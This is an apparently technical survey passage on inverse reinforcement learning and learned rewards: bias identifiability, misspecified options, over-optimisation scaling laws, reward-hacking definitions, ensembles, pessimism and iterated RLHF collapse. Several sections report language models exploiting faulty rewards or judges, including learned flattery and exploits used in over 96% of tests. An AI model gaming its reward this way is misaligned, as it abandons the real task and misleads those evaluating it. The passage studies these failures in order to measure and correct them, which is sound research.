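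Observing the owner in other environments does not necessarily help, because each planner can account for whatever the owner does there. A machine with no information about the planner cannot guarantee low regret by acting cautiously, because for any policy it follows, there is a reward for which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. The second, third and fourth descriptions of the owner are about as simple as any can be, because a short program can build them from the policy itself. A realistic description needs extra information about how strongly each bias acts. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay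 for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's preferences would have to include such differences. This argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann call its conclusion a conjecture. The argument about the fifth description doesn't depend on that conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's reward from its exact opposite. The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen description the shortest.

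The theorem concerns learners that infer the planner and the reward together. Standard IRL avoids the problem by fixing the planner, but the fixed planner is then somewhat misspecified. Even the assumption that $\beta$ is positive matters, because it rules out an owner who aims for the worst outcome. Such assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative, concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and nobody can derive them from observation alone. People often agree about each other's motives and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions, and a learner could try to use them too.

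One way to add assumptions is to specify a few possible biases and infer their strength. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for people who plan only a few steps ahead or discount hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter might value a prize $R$ after a delay of $D$ steps at $R/(1 + 0.2D)$. This person prefers 10 now to 15 in five steps, because the delayed 15 is worth only 7.5 to them. If both prizes are 20 steps further away, they are worth 2 and 2.5, and the person prefers the 15. Someone with a constant discount factor never reverses their preference this way, so a learner that allows for both types can tell them apart. Deciding whether the patient or the impatient choice shows what the person really wants still requires a normative assumption.

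Another approach is to learn the biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using demonstrations from many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group concluded that learning the biases is difficult without prior knowledge of them.

### Options the learner did not consider

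A learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan named this problem in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) and, according to Skalse and Abate, found that it can be catastrophic in some cases.

Suppose the road is closed for a month and the owner reluctantly sends every parcel through the yard. A learner that models the road as open infers, under the optimal model, that the penalty for the yard is at most 0.9, when it is really 3. Once the road reopens, the robot may continue to cross the yard, with a regret of 2.1 per trip. Conversely, if the owner's remote control had no button for the yard route, a learner that models the route as available will wrongly infer that the owner strongly dislikes the yard.

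Overlooking an option can be harmless. Under the Boltzmann model, the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on those two actions. A learner that ignores all trips by a third route can still compare the road and the yard correctly, although it learns nothing about the third route. The error is more serious if the learner mistakes those trips for trips by another route. For instance, if its map lacks a footpath beside the school, it may record every walk along the path as a trip through the yard.

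### Demonstrators who are still learning

The standard models also assume that people already know what they like. Someone who has just bought a delivery robot may try the yard a few times to find out whether they like it, and a learner could mistake these experiments for a preference for the yard.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied this with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. In each of 50 rounds, the person suggests an arm, a robot decides which arm to pull, and the person sees whether it pays. The robot sees the suggestions but never the payouts. Chan and colleagues trained robots to assist people who follow various learning strategies, and one robot to assist a person who knows the best arm and occasionally slips. They then compared the total payout with what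 the person would have won alone:

| How the person learns | Change if the robot knows the strategy | Change if the robot assumes an expert who slips |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the arm with the best record so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm in proportion to the chance that it is best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that could plausibly be very good (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
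| Follows a near-optimal strategy (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the wrong model, the robot's help was worse than no help for every learner but one. A robot that always pulls the person's most frequent suggestion helps an expert who sometimes makes mistakes, but it can keep a learner on a worse arm. If the best arm fails on an early try, the person suggests another, the robot keeps pulling that one, and the person never finds out that the first arm was better. But the robot's model did not have to be exactly right, since a robot trained to help the first type of learner in the table also helped the next three.

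People who learn badly can be easy to help. Staying after a win and switching after a loss is a poor strategy, because the person leaves even the best arm whenever it fails to pay. But the robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last pull paid out, and so do the learning itself. With help, these people averaged 3.5 fewer payouts than if they had always pulled the best arm, which is close to the best unassisted strategy's shortfall of 3.2. The people in these experiments were simulated and used simple strategies, and real people may learn differently.

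In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer from such a person without intervening. They first consider a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. An observer who predicts that the person's last action is the best one does almost as well as the person. But no method can reliably recover the reward itself. A person may eventually pick an option worth 1 nearly every time whether the alternative is worth 0.9 or 0, so their behaviour doesn't show how much worse the alternative is.

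The reward can be recovered if the person instead settles into Boltzmann-rational behaviour, because they keep choosing worse options at a rate that depends on how much worse those options are. The observer looks for the reward whose Boltzmann policy matches how often the person has chosen each action so far. Early choices made in ignorance distort these frequencies, but their influence fades if the person's total error in estimating the reward grows more slowly than the number of steps. The observer has to know $\beta$, and also the sum of the rewards over all actions, because adding a constant to every reward would not change the person's choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer can also learn to predict this person's eventual policy with little total error. Their analysis assumes that the true reward stays the same while the person learns about it.

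## How optimisation enlarges errors in a learned reward

Skalse and Abate expect that nobody will ever remove all ambiguity and misspecification from IRL, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The second stage will therefore nearly always optimise a reward that is partly wrong. The harm depends on the size of the errors and how often the new policy visits the states where they occur.

### When every error is small

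Let $\hat R$ be the learned reward and $R^*$ the true one, and suppose they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action. As in the guarantee for beating a demonstrator, the learned reward then misjudges the return of any policy by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best under the learned one, and write $J^*$ and $\hat J$ for returns under the two rewards. The regret then splits into three parts:

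$$J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\hat\pi) = \big[J^*(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J^*(\hat\pi)\big] \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The first part is how much the learned reward underrates the best policy, and the third is how much it overrates the chosen one. Each is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The middle part cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest return under the learned reward. With errors of at most 0.1, regret is at most 2 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and at most 20 at $\gamma = 0.99$. These bounds do not depend on the optimiser's power or the number of states.

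The bound requires a limit on the largest error anywhere. Engineers normally measure something else, the average error on a sample of data.

### Rare errors and the average

Suppose the delivery robot's learned reward is exact everywhere except in one loading bay, where it is 100 per step instead of 0. If the bay accounts for one in 10,000 samples, the average error is only 0.01. Putting 0.01 into the bound would give a regret of at most 0.2. But a robot that parks in the bay permanently collects nearly $100/(1-0.9) = 1{,}000$ in learned reward, compared with 8.1 for making the delivery. It never delivers anything, so its regret is 8.1.

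The occupancy measure explains the difference:

$$\hat J(\pi) - J^*(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\,\big(\hat R(s,a) - R^*(s,a)\big)$$

A test on recorded data weights each error in the learned reward by how often the state where it occurs appears in the data. Under optimisation, the weight depends on how often the new policy reaches that state, and optimisation also chooses the policy. A state that makes up 0.01% of the data can therefore become nearly all of the robot's experience.

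Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse the same problem for language models trained against an automated judge. They assume that training turns the original model $\pi_0$ into one proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(\lambda r)$, where $r$ is the judge's score and $\lambda$ is the strength of optimisation. They prove that

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \times \text{coverage factor} \times \text{variance of the judge's error}$$

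Regret here includes the penalty for moving away from the original model. The variance is over the outputs that experts have labelled. The coverage factor compares how common an output could become under optimisation with how common it is among those labelled outputs. It is the largest such ratio for any output and any reward between the judge's and the true one. For the loading bay, a factor of this kind would be close to 10,000.

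Their worked example has one good output, with a true reward of 0, and many bad ones, with a true reward of −1. The judge wrongly scores the bad outputs higher than the good one. If it gives them a score of 1 and the original model produces them 0.1% of the time, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. At $\lambda = 5$, 13% of the trained model's outputs are bad, and at $\lambda = 10$, 96% are.

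Labelling more outputs from the original model is inefficient, because few of them are bad. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose "envelope sampling", which chooses outputs to label by how common they could become under any plausible reward. In practice, one can train a model against the uncorrected judge, sample from it and keep the less probable outputs more often. With 1,000 different bad outputs, their theorem implies that about 20,000 labels chosen by envelope sampling would almost certainly fix the judge. With 1.8 million labels from the original model, at least a fifth of the final model's outputs would probably still be bad at $\lambda = 10$.

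This comparison is extreme because the example corrects only the outputs that an expert has labelled, whereas a real reward model would generalise from one bad output to similar ones. The method also assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which users usually cannot verify. But in experiments on writing clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced the exploitation, while correcting it with ordinary samples did not.

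### The selection effect

Even small, common errors cause trouble. Suppose 100 options have the same true value, and a reward model's scores add independent standard normal noise to that value. The option with the highest score is the one with the largest noise, so its score is too high by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 options, the average error rises to about 3.9. Choosing the option with the highest score creates this upward bias, even though the score of any option picked in advance is unbiased.

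When the options also differ in true value, choosing the highest score favours high true value as well as favourable noise. If true values and noise both have a standard normal distribution, the best-scoring of 100 options has, on average, a score of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal noise: for each extra point of score, the expected true value rises by the fraction of the score's variance that comes from true value. Noise of this kind makes optimisation less effective, but more optimisation still raises true value.

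Rare, large errors have a different effect. Suppose true values are standard normal and the reward model scores nearly every option perfectly, but one option in 1,000 confuses it and gets a score of 100 regardless of its value. The last column of the table shows the average true value of the winner:

| Number of options | Overrating of the winner: equal options, normal noise | True value of the winner: varied options, rare large errors |
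|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

Over-optimisation occurs when searching more options first improves the result and then worsens it. A search through 100 options usually finds a good one because it includes no faulty scores, but a search through 10,000 almost certainly includes one and does no better than a random choice. It would do worse than chance if the options with faulty scores were worse than average.

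### When one reward can exploit another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising one reward could never be bad for another. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that counts only the first two rooms is safe by this definition. A reward that counts only the first is not, because it favours cleaning that room over cleaning the other two. Leaving rooms out is harmless here as long as their combined value is no more than that of a single room the reward counts.

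That example has a finite number of policies. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. But if the set includes all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same holds if the set is restricted to policies within a small distance of optimal.

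The delivery robot example shows why. If IRL infers a yard penalty of 2 instead of the true 3, the yard route returns 7 under the learned reward and 6 under the true one. Both rewards still rank the road first, the yard second and the depot last. But a robot that takes the road on 80% of trips and otherwise stays at the depot earns 6.48 under both rewards, so the true reward ranks it above a robot that always crosses the yard, and the learned reward ranks it below. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so mixing two policies can produce any return between theirs, and almost any difference between two rewards changes how they rank some pair of policies.

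The example also shows how strict the definition is. Training could move from the mixture to the yard, and so get worse for a while, but the road is still optimal under the learned reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that a good one needs a threshold for the true reward. Under the resulting definition, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the learned reward must correlate with the true one under some reference policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the learned reward yields less true reward than that policy does. By this standard, inferring a penalty of 2 is harmless, but the error in the loading bay is not.

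Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are best seen as aids to finding a policy, and that people should validate the policy before deploying it. This is sound advice even under the weaker definition, because a policy's score on a faulty reward is no evidence that the policy doesn't exploit the fault.

### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies rewards that are correct about some features and omit others. In its example, a company that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The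 designers choose to optimise only revenue and engagement.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. Optimisation moves resources from the second pair to the first. The total rises to its highest possible value, 20, when all four are at 5. But revenue and engagement can still improve, so optimisation continues until they reach 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The total is then down to 14.1, although the company's chosen score has risen at every step.

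Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be unlimited if two conditions hold. The first is that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some feature omitted from the reward can fall far enough. Diminishing returns on each feature help to produce the first condition, since the last units of revenue add little value and require a large loss of well-being. The result holds for every optimiser that eventually maximises the incomplete reward.

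The theorem depends on features competing for the same resources. If a delivery robot can be both fast and quiet, a reward that omits noise won't necessarily make it louder. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss disappears if the machine holds every omitted feature constant, but this is hard to arrange for features that nobody has listed. They also propose that people keep revising the reward as the machine works.

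In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound on how much information a fixed reward over outcomes must contain for a very capable machine to optimise it safely. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer among those that optimising an arbitrary reward would produce. The second is one divided by the probability that any particular outcome is attainable, because the reward must identify an acceptable alternative whenever the first choice is impossible.

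They argue that the product is prohibitively large for something like a coding agent that runs an energy grid. A single safe outcome might take terabytes to specify, and a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes. Those figures don't come from the theorem. If the safety threshold is 0.5, on a scale where the best outcome is 1, and optimising an arbitrary reward earns about 0.001, the first factor is 4 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes, or different clusters of outcomes, are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on how good the case is that safe outcomes are extremely rare and that generalisation is poor.

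### Measurements of over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each of these smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

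They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy. The gold reward, measured from its starting level, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

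The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. The first term is the gain from optimising, and the second is the growing loss from the reward model's errors. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where errors cancel half the gain, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, then successfully predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

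Results improved with larger reward models and more comparisons, but there was almost no improvement with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, though its gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence. Normally distributed noise alone would never make the gold reward fall, so its decline after the peak is evidence of other kinds of error.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the height of the peak depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their learned reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the learned models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each to choose among up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward. The peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number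 of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

Their explanation returns to the selection effect. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about the others, so the data can at best identify the winner among $2M$. The expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows like $\sqrt{2\log n}$. A limit of $K$ on the divergence similarly restricts the policy to about the best one in $e^K$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards and $p$ the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

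$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

It follows that $K$ should grow with $\log M$. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

The data fit this law well but do not rule out others. For the smallest reward model, it explained 99.2% of the variation, while growth with $\log M$ explained 99.0%. For the two larger models, the square root fitted better when labels were free of noise. Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the gold reward, which an engineer with only a learned reward cannot do. Neither study tested its curves on human judgements, and Aouad and colleagues selected among existing responses instead of training a policy.

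Optimising an imperfect reward does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the true reward makes every score wrong but changes no ranking. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can instead rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

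A fault in the reward also does no harm if the policy never finds it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight language models on a faulty reward and kept the true reward for evaluation. Only two learned to exploit the fault. After fine-tuning on data that included examples of the exploit, models that had not learned it before began to use it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two of them used it in over 96% of final tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes such behaviour as a structural consequence of optimising imperfect rewards with capable models. *Countdown-Code* suggests that the behaviour also depends on what a model has already learned.

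### Why unlimited data may not be enough

More data does not always prevent over-optimisation. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show that the two-stage method can miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training. Their argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent the true reward.

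Suppose that summaries improve with length up to 60 words and get worse after that, but the reward model can only represent reward as a straight-line function of length. The original language model mostly writes summaries of 20 to 50 words. The line that best fits comparisons between these summaries slopes upwards, and more comparisons of the same kind only confirm the slope. Optimisation then keeps making the summaries longer, even past 60 words. The best line for summaries of around 100 words would slope downwards, but the reward model was fitted to shorter ones.

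In general, the first stage finds the parameters that minimise the average error on responses from the original policy $\pi_1$. Once training has reached a policy $\pi_i$, the best parameters are those that minimise the error on responses from $\pi_i$. If the family of reward functions included the true reward, the same parameters would be best for both policies. Otherwise the best parameters generally differ, and $\pi_i$ is trained on a reward fitted to responses from $\pi_1$.

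The correction, called importance weighting, reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. A comparison between responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$ receives the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)\,\pi_i(y' \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)\,\pi_1(y' \mid x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write each of two long summaries, the comparison between them gets nine times the weight. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the weighted reward model becomes as accurate on the current policy's responses as any model in its family can be. Exact correction would require refitting the reward model after every policy update, but they refit it only once or twice, at intervals of 100,000 training samples. They then penalise divergence from the latest policy instead of the original one.

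On a summarisation task scored by a gold reward model, the share of a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries that beat the reference summary rose from 63% under standard training to 74%, averaged over three runs. For three other models, the share rose from 81% to 90%, 47% to 75% and 65% to 80%. Gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 percentage points.

The evidence that the weighting caused these gains is weaker. In a separate test, standard training scored 59.6%. Moving the reference point for the divergence penalty, with no new reward model, raised this to 67.5%. Adding one reweighted reward model raised it to 68.6%, and adding a second raised it to 71.7%. The weighting in the language experiments was also very weak. Large weights make estimates unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.014. The experiments therefore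 support the whole training procedure more than the theory behind it. Ackermann and colleagues also note that even an exact correction would not guarantee the best policy. No weighting can help if the original data contain no long summaries.

### Staying near a reference policy

The most common defence is to penalise or limit divergence from a reference policy, usually the one that produced the data. This keeps the new policy close to outputs on which the reward model has been accurate. But a limit on average divergence still allows large increases in the probability of individual outputs. With a limit of 1 nat, a policy can raise the probability of an output from one in 10,000 to about 16%, provided it changes little else.

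In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a divergence penalty worked like stopping early. It raised the learned reward reached at a given divergence but not the gold reward, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping early still helps when people know roughly where to stop. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even very little information about the true reward can improve on an uninformed policy if optimisation is weak enough. However, stopping early also keeps the policy close to the reference policy, including its faults, and gives up some of the improvement that learning a reward was meant to provide.

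### Pessimism and ensembles

A pessimistic learner assigns each action the lowest reward that the evidence reasonably allows, and optimises that. Suppose this cautious reward $R_{\text{low}}$ is never above the true one, and let $\pi_{\text{low}}$ be the best policy under it. Then

$$J^*(\pi_{\text{low}}) \;\ge\; J_{\text{low}}(\pi_{\text{low}}) \;\ge\; J_{\text{low}}(\pi^*), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{regret} \;\le\; J^*(\pi^*) - J_{\text{low}}(\pi^*)$$

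The regret now depends only on how much the learner underrates the best policy. If the data show that a delivery is worth at least 9.8 and that the road carries no penalty, the regret is at most 0.81 × 0.2, or about 0.16. Uncertainty about the loading bay now lowers the bay's reward, so it can no longer draw the robot there. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, as long as the data cover the relevant behaviour. If the data include no trips by road, pessimism might keep the robot at the depot.

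The guarantee also requires reliable estimates of uncertainty, which neural networks don't readily provide. A common substitute is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the overrating of the highest-scoring option among 100 from 2.5 to 1.1. But models trained on the same data tend to share mistakes. If half of the error variance is common to all five, the overrating falls only to 1.9, and adding more models cannot bring it below 1.8. In one of McKinney and colleagues' grid worlds, averaging five networks removed the worst failures. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded from experiments with language models that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An error that comes from a wrong behavioural model will usually affect every member of the ensemble alike, so their agreement is not evidence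 that the error is absent.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies the idea of IRL to reward functions that people write by hand. The machine does not take the stated reward $\tilde R$ literally. It assumes that the designer chose $\tilde R$ because optimising it works well in the environment the designer had in mind:

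$$P(\tilde R \mid R^*) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, J^*(\pi_{\tilde R})\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\tilde R}$ is the policy that optimises the stated reward, and $J^*$ is its true return in that environment. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over true rewards.

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot sets the reward at 10 for a delivery and −3 for the yard, with an ice-free town in mind. The robot then moves to a town where a two-step route crosses a frozen pond. The stated reward gives ice a value of 0 if taken literally, so crossing the pond returns 9 and beats the road's 8.1. But any value for ice would have worked equally well in the first town, so the stated reward is no evidence that ice is safe. If the robot considers every penalty from 0 to 20 equally likely, the pond returns −1 on average, and the robot takes the road. If ice turns out to be harmless, the robot earns 0.9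 less per trip than it would have by crossing the pond.

The robot must be able to represent ice as separate from road. If its sensors classify ice as road, it has nothing to be uncertain about, and the problem of omitted features returns. A robot that is very uncertain and cautious may refuse to do anything in an unfamiliar town.

### Looking for the fault afterwards

IRL can also help diagnose a policy that has already exploited its reward. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's responses before and after RLHF and infers a reward that explains the change. It then breaks that reward into interpretable features and looks for those that contribute unusually much to known examples of exploitation. Retraining can remove or penalise those features.

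The inferred rewards correlated with the rewards used in training at 0.89 or higher, and the flagged features identified exploitative responses with a precision above 90%. Retraining reduced the exploitation and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level. Beigi and colleagues do not claim to recover the exact training reward, because many rewards could explain the same change. Their diagnosis also needs a small set of exploitative responses, so somebody has to notice the problem first.

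## What happens when the reward is relearned as the policy changes

Engineers can respond to over-optimisation by asking people for more feedback. If the delivery robot parks in a loading bay that its reward overrates, the owner can give this behaviour a bad score, and an engineer can retrain the reward model and then the policy. In iterated RLHF, engineers repeatedly collect comparisons between the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. Reward learning and optimisation are still separate steps, but the policy now produces the responses used to retrain the reward model, which is then used to optimise the policy further.

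### What several rounds achieve

In simulations, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that retraining the reward model reduces over-optimisation but does not remove it (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*). Like Gao and colleagues, they replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the learned reward models had 70 million. In the first round, the gold reward turned negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the original model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance if each round's policy started from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

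The best reward models were trained on comparisons from all rounds. A model trained on 1,000 comparisons sampled from all rounds did only slightly better than one trained on the newest 1,000, so much of the advantage of using all rounds seems to come from the amount of data. But the model trained on the newest 1,000 still did much better than the first round's model, which had the same amount of data, so feedback on the current policy's behaviour helps even without more data.

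Retraining the reward did not reliably repair a policy that had already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, over-optimisation returned in the second round, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, but it limits how much a policy can build on earlier rounds.

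### A two-level problem

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi$ the reward model's. $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the policy's average learned reward, minus the usual penalty for divergence, and $L(\theta,\phi)$ is the reward model's error on feedback about that policy's outputs. If engineers fully retrain the reward model after every change to the policy, the whole process has the objective

$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\phi} L(\theta,\phi)$$

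When the policy changes, people judge different outputs, so the reward model learns from different data. The retrained reward model then changes what the policy learns to do, and therefore the next set of outputs.

This dependence undermines some standard guarantees. In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that a common tool for proving that training approaches the best policy assumes a reward that doesn't depend on the policy. They study SAIL, a method that reduces the two levels to a single objective. For a simple class of policies, their guarantee that this objective has a single peak holds only near the starting policy. Adding a penalty for moving away from a reference policy extends the guarantee to a wider region. Training then finds the best policy for the penalised objective, but that policy may not be the best under the true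 reward.

Researchers also disagree about which level should lead. In the formula above, the policy leads and the reward model responds. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the reverse order, in which a designer chooses the reward while anticipating the policy it will produce. The side that leads takes its influence on the other into account.

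### The missing part of the gradient

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, put the policy first and ask how its objective changes when $\theta$ changes. By the chain rule, the gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{usual policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{influence on the future reward model}}$$

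Ordinary training uses only the first part because it freezes the reward model while the policy learns. The second part, called parameter steering, measures how changing the policy would alter the retrained reward model, and how that would alter the policy's score.

Suppose the delivery robot can choose its speed $v$, and the true reward for a trip is $4v - v^2$. The best speed is 2, which earns 4. The reward model can only represent rewards of the form $\phi v$. After each round, the owner scores trips at the current speed, and retraining sets $\phi = 4 - v$ so that the model gives the right score at that speed. At a speed of 2, the learned reward is $2v$, which correctly scores the trip at 4 but wrongly gives faster trips higher scores.

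If the policy takes a small step in each round, ordinary training raises the speed as long as $\phi$ is positive, so the speed settles at 4, where the true reward is 0, the same as for standing still. Each retraining corrects the score at the current speed, and the next policy update exploits the error at slightly higher speeds. The steering term is $v \times d\phi/dv = -v$. Adding it to the usual gradient gives $4 - 2v$, the slope of the true reward, so a policy that follows both terms stops at 2.

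Retraining can also preserve an error indefinitely. Gauthier and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the policy always produces features in proportion to their weights. Suppose the initial weight on noise is wrongly set to a tenth of the weight on speed. Every trip then combines speed and noise in the same ratio, so the feedback can't reveal whether the owner liked the speed or the noise. Retraining scales both weights up or down together, so it never corrects the ratio. Gauthier and colleagues use "alignment collapse" for the general failure, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and generates data that reinforce them.

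### Testing a correction

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the steering term to each output's score. Calculating the term exactly is impractical for large models. If $U$ is the true reward and $r_\phi$ the learned one, the simplest approximation is

$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\|^2$$

multiplied by an adjustable weight. It lowers the score of outputs that the reward model overrates and raises the score of those it underrates. The effect is larger for outputs whose learned reward is more sensitive to the model's parameters.

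In a controlled simulation, a policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space where the true reward had one sharp peak. The reward model was a small neural network that learned from only the latest 50 samples. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary training first moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. The correction had an advantage because its formula uses the true reward, which ordinary training could not use when updating the policy. Ordinary training failed mainly when the reward model was too simple or lost too much of its earlier data. A larger reward network largely removed the drift, and so did keeping all past data, although increasing the number of stored samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help.

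Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 rounds with one prompt per round. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt and learned to imitate the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. A frozen copy of the original model supplied the simulated true preferences. A second version of the correction chose responses without using those preferences. If the latest retraining had reduced the lead of a kind of response over a reference response, this version treated the reward model as having been overconfident about that kind.

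Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness:

| Correction | Wins against ordinary training | Losses | Ties | Share of wins, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With access to the simulated true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Without access to them | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

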